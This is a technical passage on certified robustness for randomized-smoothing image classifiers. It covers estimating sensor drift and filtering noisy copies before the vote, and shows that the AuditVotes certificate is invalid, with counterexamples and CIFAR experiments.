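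A different certificate, which compares two single images, also uses the name "Wasserstein". *Wasserstein Smoothing* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) treats an image as a distribution of light that sums to 1. The distance between two images is the amount of light that has to move, multiplied by the number of pixels it travels. The method adds Laplace noise to the flow of light between neighbouring pixels, which changes the total brightness of a region less than independent pixel noise does. The best median certified radius was 0.0132 on MNIST and 0.000223 on CIFAR-10.

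On this scale, moving a digit sideways by one pixel is a distance of 1, about 76 times the MNIST radius. The distance might suit a very slight blur, and it ignores overall brightness because the images are normalized. It gives no information about an error rate over many scenes. Levine and Feizi's distance is based on moving light within one image, whereas Kumar and colleagues' is based on moving probability between images.

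### Measuring the change in the field

The theorems assume a known bound on the distance between $P$ and $Q$, which is the hardest number to obtain in practice. Weber and colleagues describe estimating Hellinger distances from realistic data as largely an open problem. In the later thesis, Weber calls this perhaps the method's most significant practical limitation.

A certificate needs an upper bound on the Hellinger distance between the old and new cameras' frame distributions. Comparing collected frames directly does not give a useful one, because a finite set of frames has a Hellinger distance of 1 from any continuous distribution, including the one it came from. By the data-processing inequality, comparing a summary, such as the brightness histogram, gives only a lower bound, though a meaningful one. A second network's failure to tell old frames from new ones does not prove that the cameras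 are alike either.

An upper bound therefore requires a noise model with extremely accurate parameters. For independent Gaussian noise and a known scene, $H$ stays below 0.1 only if the variance changes by no more than about 0.1%. If all coordinates share one variance, 13 dark frames are enough to measure it with a standard error of 0.1%. If each coordinate has its own variance, the same precision takes about two million frames, or 18 hours at 30 frames a second. After 11 minutes, the standard error is still 1% in every coordinate. Errors of that size over the whole frame correspond to the distance of 0.78 that made the bound useless, even if the camera has not changed.

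Wasserstein distance has an advantage here, because any pairing of images from the old and new sensors gives an upper bound on it. An engineer can photograph the same scenes with both sensors from the same position and average the distances between the paired images. For an ageing camera, the laboratory would have to store reference frames of a fixed scene while the camera is new, to compare with later frames of the same scene.

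Comparing a single frame from each sensor doesn't isolate the change between them, because even two frames of the same scene from the same camera contain different noise and, at $\tau = 0.02$, are 11 apart. Averaging many frames isolates the lasting changes, such as hot pixels and drift in the black level. With 1,000 frames from each sensor, the remaining noise has a length of 0.35, which would lower the accuracy bound by 27 percentage points at $\sigma = 0.5$. The engineer can estimate this remainder and subtract it from the squared distance, but the estimate needs its own confidence limit. Averaging also removes the change in the random noise, which the engineer has to add back using a noise model like the one that gave 0.039.

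If labelled frames from the changed sensor are available, counting errors on them is better than using a distance-based bound. With 50 errors in 1,000 frames, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the new error rate is about 7% at 99% confidence, without any assumption about how the sensor changed. Distance-based bounds are useful before such frames exist, for example when a manufacturer has to state how much a camera may drift before its next inspection.

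## Discarding doubtful readings before the vote

Many sensor pipelines discard bad readings, for example when a value is out of range or the network is unsure of its answer. If the pipeline checks only the reading itself, before adding smoothing noise, the certificate still holds, because every accepted reading in the certified ball gets the same label. The certificate may no longer hold if the pipeline checks the noisy copies and counts votes only among those that pass.

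In *AuditVotes*, Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) deliberately discard doubtful readings before the vote. They designed the method for networks that classify the nodes of a graph, then extended it to images, where it discards every noisy copy for which the network's highest output probability is 0.9 or less. They put the vote share among the remaining copies into the ordinary radius formula and state that this is valid for any filter. They report that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 rose from 41.0% to 67.1% without retraining. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* shows that the theorem behind these figures is false, and works out which certificates are valid for a filtered vote.

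### Two probabilities that look alike

Suppose a filter discards nine noisy copies out of ten, and the base classifier labels nine out of ten survivors "bus". The share for "bus" among retained copies is 90%, but the probability that a copy is both retained and labelled "bus" is only 9%. Write $s_y(x)$ for this joint probability for label $y$, and $\zeta(x)$ for the probability that the filter retains a copy. The share among retained copies is

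$$p_y(x) = \frac{s_y(x)}{\zeta(x)}.$$

At any one reading, every joint probability is divided by the same $\zeta$, so both versions agree on the winner, but they differ in how fast its lead can shrink. The half-space argument bounds how much the probability of a fixed region can change when the Gaussian cloud moves. The readings that the filter retains and the network labels "bus" form such a region, so the argument applies to $s_y$. It does not apply to $p_y$, because $\zeta$ also changes as the cloud moves.

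With joint probabilities of 9% for "bus" and 1% for "tram", the ordinary formula gives a radius of $0.49\sigma$. With shares of 90% and 10%, it gives $1.28\sigma$.

The error in Lai and colleagues' proof is in the half-space argument, which requires "retained and labelled bus" to have a probability of at least $p_1$ at the original reading, when the assumptions guarantee only $\zeta p_1$. The proof later cancels the retention probability at the disturbed reading, which is valid but doesn't restore the factor missing at the original one. The bound on the rival label is sound, since a joint probability never exceeds the corresponding share. Their separate proof for graphs appears to have a similar gap, because it weights groups of noisy graphs by their probabilities before filtering instead of after.

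### A counterexample in one dimension

Suppose the reading is a single number and $\sigma = 1$. At the noisy value $u$, the network gives label 1 a probability of $9^u/(1+9^u)$ and label 0 the remaining probability. One of these probabilities exceeds 0.9 only when $u$ is above 1 or below −1, so a confidence filter with a threshold of 0.9 discards every noisy value from −1 to 1.

| Reading | Retained with label 0 | Retained with label 1 | Share of label 0 among retained |
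|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 18.4% | 13.6% | 57.6% |
| 0.01 | 15.6% | 16.1% | 49.2% |

At −0.1, the share of 57.6% gives a claimed radius of 0.191. By symmetry, the decision boundary is at 0, only 0.1 away, and the label has already changed at 0.01. The joint probabilities give

$$\tfrac12\left(\Phi^{-1}(0.184)-\Phi^{-1}(0.136)\right) = \tfrac12(-0.9+1.1) = 0.1,$$

which is exactly the distance to the boundary.

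The filter does harm here because it keeps only copies far from the reading. In the tails of a Gaussian, a small shift changes the density by a large factor, so it also greatly changes the balance between the two tails, and the effect grows as the tails move further apart. If the filter discards everything within 3 of zero, a reading where label 0 has 90% of the retained votes is only 0.33 from the boundary. If it discards everything within 10, the distance is 0.11. The ordinary formula gives 1.28 in both cases. The vote share among retained copies therefore cannot prove any positive radius unless something else is known about the filter.

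### Filters that keep a convex set

The ordinary formula is valid for shares among retained copies if the retained readings form a convex set, so that every point on the straight line between two retained readings is also retained. Restricting a Gaussian to a convex set never increases its spread in any direction, and with less spread, the shares change less when the Gaussian shifts.

Some sensor checks qualify because the readings they keep form a convex set. Examples are requiring average brightness to lie between two limits, or two redundant thermometers to agree to within a degree. Requiring every pixel to lie between black and white also qualifies, but it is useless with smoothing noise. At $\sigma = 0.5$, a mid-grey coordinate stays in range 68% of the time, so practically no noisy copy of a 150,528-coordinate frame would pass. Clipping the values is better than discarding the copy,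 because it leaves the ordinary certificate intact.

A rule that drops nearly black frames keeps everything outside some region around black, and that retained set is not convex. Confidence filters usually leave a non-convex set too, because they remove a strip between two labels. The ordinary formula can fail even when a non-convex retained set is in one piece. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* gives an L-shaped region where, with $\sigma = 0.15$, a shift of 0.01 lowers a label's share from 52.7% to 49.9%, although the formula guarantees a majority at that distance.

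### Counting discarded copies in the denominator

For any other fixed filter, the joint probabilities always give a valid radius:

$$r = \frac\sigma2\left(\Phi^{-1}(s_1)-\Phi^{-1}(s_2)\right),$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ belong to the top label and the runner-up. The classifier itself stays the same. Only the counting changes: if the filter retains 5,000 of 10,000 copies and 4,500 of those say "bus", the Clopper-Pearson bound uses 4,500 out of 10,000. No larger radius can follow from $s_1$ and $s_2$ alone, because for any such pair there is a filter that puts the boundary exactly at this distance.

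In *Denoised Smoothing with Sample Rejection for Robustifying Pretrained Classifiers*, Sheikholeslami, Lin and colleagues introduced the idea of treating rejection as one more outcome. They bound the runner-up's probability by whatever is left after the top label and the rejected copies. The newer procedure also bounds each rival's probability from its own count and uses the smaller result, splitting the error probability between the bounds.

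In Däubener, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees*, "uncertain" can itself win the vote, which leads to two further guarantees. Suppose 60% of all copies say "bus", 30% are uncertain and 10% say "tram":

| Guarantee | Radius |
|---|---|
| "Bus" keeps winning, even against "uncertain" | $0.39\sigma$ |
| "Bus" keeps winning among retained copies | $0.77\sigma$ |
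| No other label wins, though "uncertain" may | $1.28\sigma$ |

Putting the shares among retained copies into the formula would give $1.07\sigma$, which is not a valid radius for the second guarantee. The third guarantee suits a car that can slow down or hand over control when the vote is uncertain. The benefit was small in practice. Däubener and colleagues set the uncertainty limit so that ordinary accuracy on validation images fell by at most 1%, and certified accuracy at radii from 0.2 to 0.8 rose by at most 1.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

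The same counting rule works for real exposures, with "dropped" as a third label. In the earlier certificate for photon noise, a 90% vote share allowed a distance of 0.47 in square-root intensities. If the camera drops nine exposures out of ten and 90% of the rest agree, the Hellinger calculation allows only 0.14.

### When a divergence gives a larger radius

Joint probabilities are poorly suited to certifying a filter that discards many copies, because they shrink as fewer copies are retained. The remaining method uses each class's share of the retained copies and restricts the filter's geometry instead.

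For a small shift $r$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the old and new retained distributions is about $v r^2/(2\sigma^4)$, where $v$ is the variance of the retained copies in the direction of the shift. Without a filter, $v$ is simply $\sigma^2$. Suppose that for every centre within a distance $R$ of the reading, the variance of the retained copies is at most $\Lambda\sigma^2$ in every direction. The Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha\Lambda r^2/(2\sigma^2)$, provided $\alpha r < R$. Let $h_\alpha$ be the smallest Rényi divergence to a tie, which Li and colleagues' bound supplies. The certified radius is

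$$r = \max_{\alpha\ge1}\ \min\left\{\frac R\alpha,\ \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2h_\alpha}{\alpha\Lambda}}\right\}.$$

If $\Lambda = 1$ everywhere, this is the same Rényi radius as for an unfiltered vote. With two labels and a 90% share among retained copies, it is $1.03\sigma$ however many copies the filter discards:

| Copies retained | Joint-probability radius | Rényi radius, $\Lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
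| 100% | $1.28\sigma$ | $1.03\sigma$ |
| 80% | $0.99\sigma$ | $1.03\sigma$ |
| 50% | $0.76\sigma$ | $1.03\sigma$ |
| 10% | $0.49\sigma$ | $1.03\sigma$ |

In this example, the Rényi radius is larger when the filter retains less than about 84% of the copies. This advantage shrinks if the filter spreads the copies out. For the confidence filter in the one-dimensional example, the variance of the retained copies reaches about 2.5 at the decision boundary. The Rényi certificate then gives a radius of 0.096 at the reading −0.1, slightly less than the 0.1 from joint probabilities.

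A filter with two narrow bands gives the opposite ranking. Let the reading have two coordinates, set $\sigma = 1$, and retain a noisy copy only if its second coordinate lies between 0.9 and 1 or between −1 and −0.9. The label is the band the copy landed in. The filter ignores the first coordinate, so that coordinate's variance stays 1. After filtering, the second coordinate lies between −1 and 1, and a variable confined to an interval of width 2 has a variance of at most 1. So $\Lambda = 1$ at every centre, even though the retained set is in two pieces.

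At the reading (0, −0.1), the filter retains 5.1% of the copies, and the lower band gets 54.7% of those.

| Method | Radius |
|---|---|
| Joint probabilities | 0.041 |
| Kullback-Leibler with $\Lambda = 1$ | 0.095 |
| True distance to the boundary | 0.1 |
| Shares in the ordinary formula (invalid) | 0.119 |

The best Rényi order gives a radius at least as large as the Kullback-Leibler version in the table. For unfiltered Gaussian noise, the half-space argument gave a larger radius than all the common divergences. With filtering, a divergence gives more than twice the radius of the event-based certificate, because the bound on the divergence still holds after filtering but the half-space comparison of shares does not.

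### Tests on a trained image network

The CIFAR-10.2 experiment applies the band filter to images. CIFAR-10.2 is a newer set of 2,000 test photographs with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. The filter computes a weighted sum of all pixel values in a noisy copy, using weights of Euclidean length 1, then adds an offset and keeps the copy if the absolute value of the result is between 0.0625 and 0.25. The smoothing noise has $\sigma = 0.25$, so the same variance argument gives $\Lambda = 1$ everywhere. The researchers chose the weights and offset using CIFAR-10 training images, before they had access to CIFAR-10.2. They used the ResNet-110 classifier that Lai and colleagues had released, with 10,000 noisy copies to pick each label and 100,000 new ones to compute the certificate.

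The filter retained 43% of the copies. These are the numbers of images, out of 2,000, with a correct label and a certified radius at least as large as shown:

| Certificate | Radius 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered, joint probabilities | 725 | 417 | 0 |
| Filtered, Kullback-Leibler (original analysis) | 829 | 0 | 0 |
| Filtered, best Rényi order | 892 | 713 | 381 |
| No filter | 948 | 814 | 529 |

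Joint probabilities cannot reach 0.5 here because this filter never retains more than about 48.5% of the copies. Even a unanimous vote among the retained copies would certify only about 0.44 with this many draws. The original analysis used the less favourable argument order in the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which caps the radius at 0.294. The Rényi figures come from a later analysis of the same counts. The confidence level is unaffected because every Rényi order uses the same bounds on the shares.

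Ordinary smoothing certified more images than smoothing with the filter at every radius in the table. The filter inspects each copy before the network runs, which cuts network evaluations from 220 million to 94 million. But when limited to the same 94 million evaluations, ordinary smoothing still certified 945, 806 and 522 images.

The second experiment tests the AuditVotes confidence filter itself, using the released network, $\sigma = 0.25$ and 10,000 copies per certificate. It covers all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and the 2,021 images of CIFAR-10.1, another newer test set. The filter kept 49% of the copies on CIFAR-10 and 35% on CIFAR-10.1. The table gives accuracy at radius 0.5.

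| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares among retained copies (invalid) | 60.1% | 44.1% |
| Joint probabilities | 32.0% | 17.5% |
| No filter | 39.2% | 24.0% |

On CIFAR-10, discarding doubtful readings appears to give a gain of 21 percentage points, but with a valid certificate it gives a loss of 7. In a separate comparison of nine confidence thresholds, including no filter, leaving the readings unfiltered worked best on 1,000 images, and a test on the other 9,000 confirmed this.

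A claimed radius can be correct even if its proof is weak, so the researchers also searched for label changes within the claimed radii. They picked 128 CIFAR-10.1 images without looking at the network's output. For the 107 with a positive claimed radius, they used a gradient search to find disturbed images with a different label, then checked each candidate with 250,000 new noisy copies of both the original and the disturbed image. Twelve images changed label within the claimed radius, with an overall error probability of at most 0.001. For one, "automobile" originally led "truck" by 78% of the retained votes. A disturbance of length 0.292 put "truck" ahead by 6%, although the claimed radius was at least 0.301.

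The true number of failures among those 128 images may be higher than twelve, since a search can miss label changes. The twelve disturbances it found had lengths between 86% and 99% of the lower limit on the claimed radius, so all were near the edge of the ball. Failures can be much more common under other filters. In a control problem where the permitted actions formed unions of rectangles, the invalid radius crossed the decision boundary in all 448 states tested, while the joint-probability radius crossed it in none.

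### What has to stay fixed

All three certificates assume that the filter and the base classifier do not depend on the reading. The designer may learn the filter from data, as in the CIFAR-10.2 experiment, but has to freeze it before certification. A rule that sets its brightness limits from the current frame, or compares each noisy copy with the original reading, violates this assumption because a disturbance then changes the filter as well as the noisy copies. Such a rule needs its own analysis, as does smoothing noise that depends on the reading.

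The variance limit also has to hold throughout the region, so measuring the variance of the retained copies at the reading alone is not enough. With the one-dimensional confidence filter, the retained variance reaches 2.5 at 0, although it is 0.77 at the reading 1, which looks safer than no filter. With a Rényi order of 2, the limit must hold out to twice the certified radius. For the band filters, a short proof establishes the limit at every centre. No comparable limit is available for the AuditVotes filter, whose retained set depends on the confidence of a deep network, so a designer who wants to keep such a filter has to count the discarded copies.
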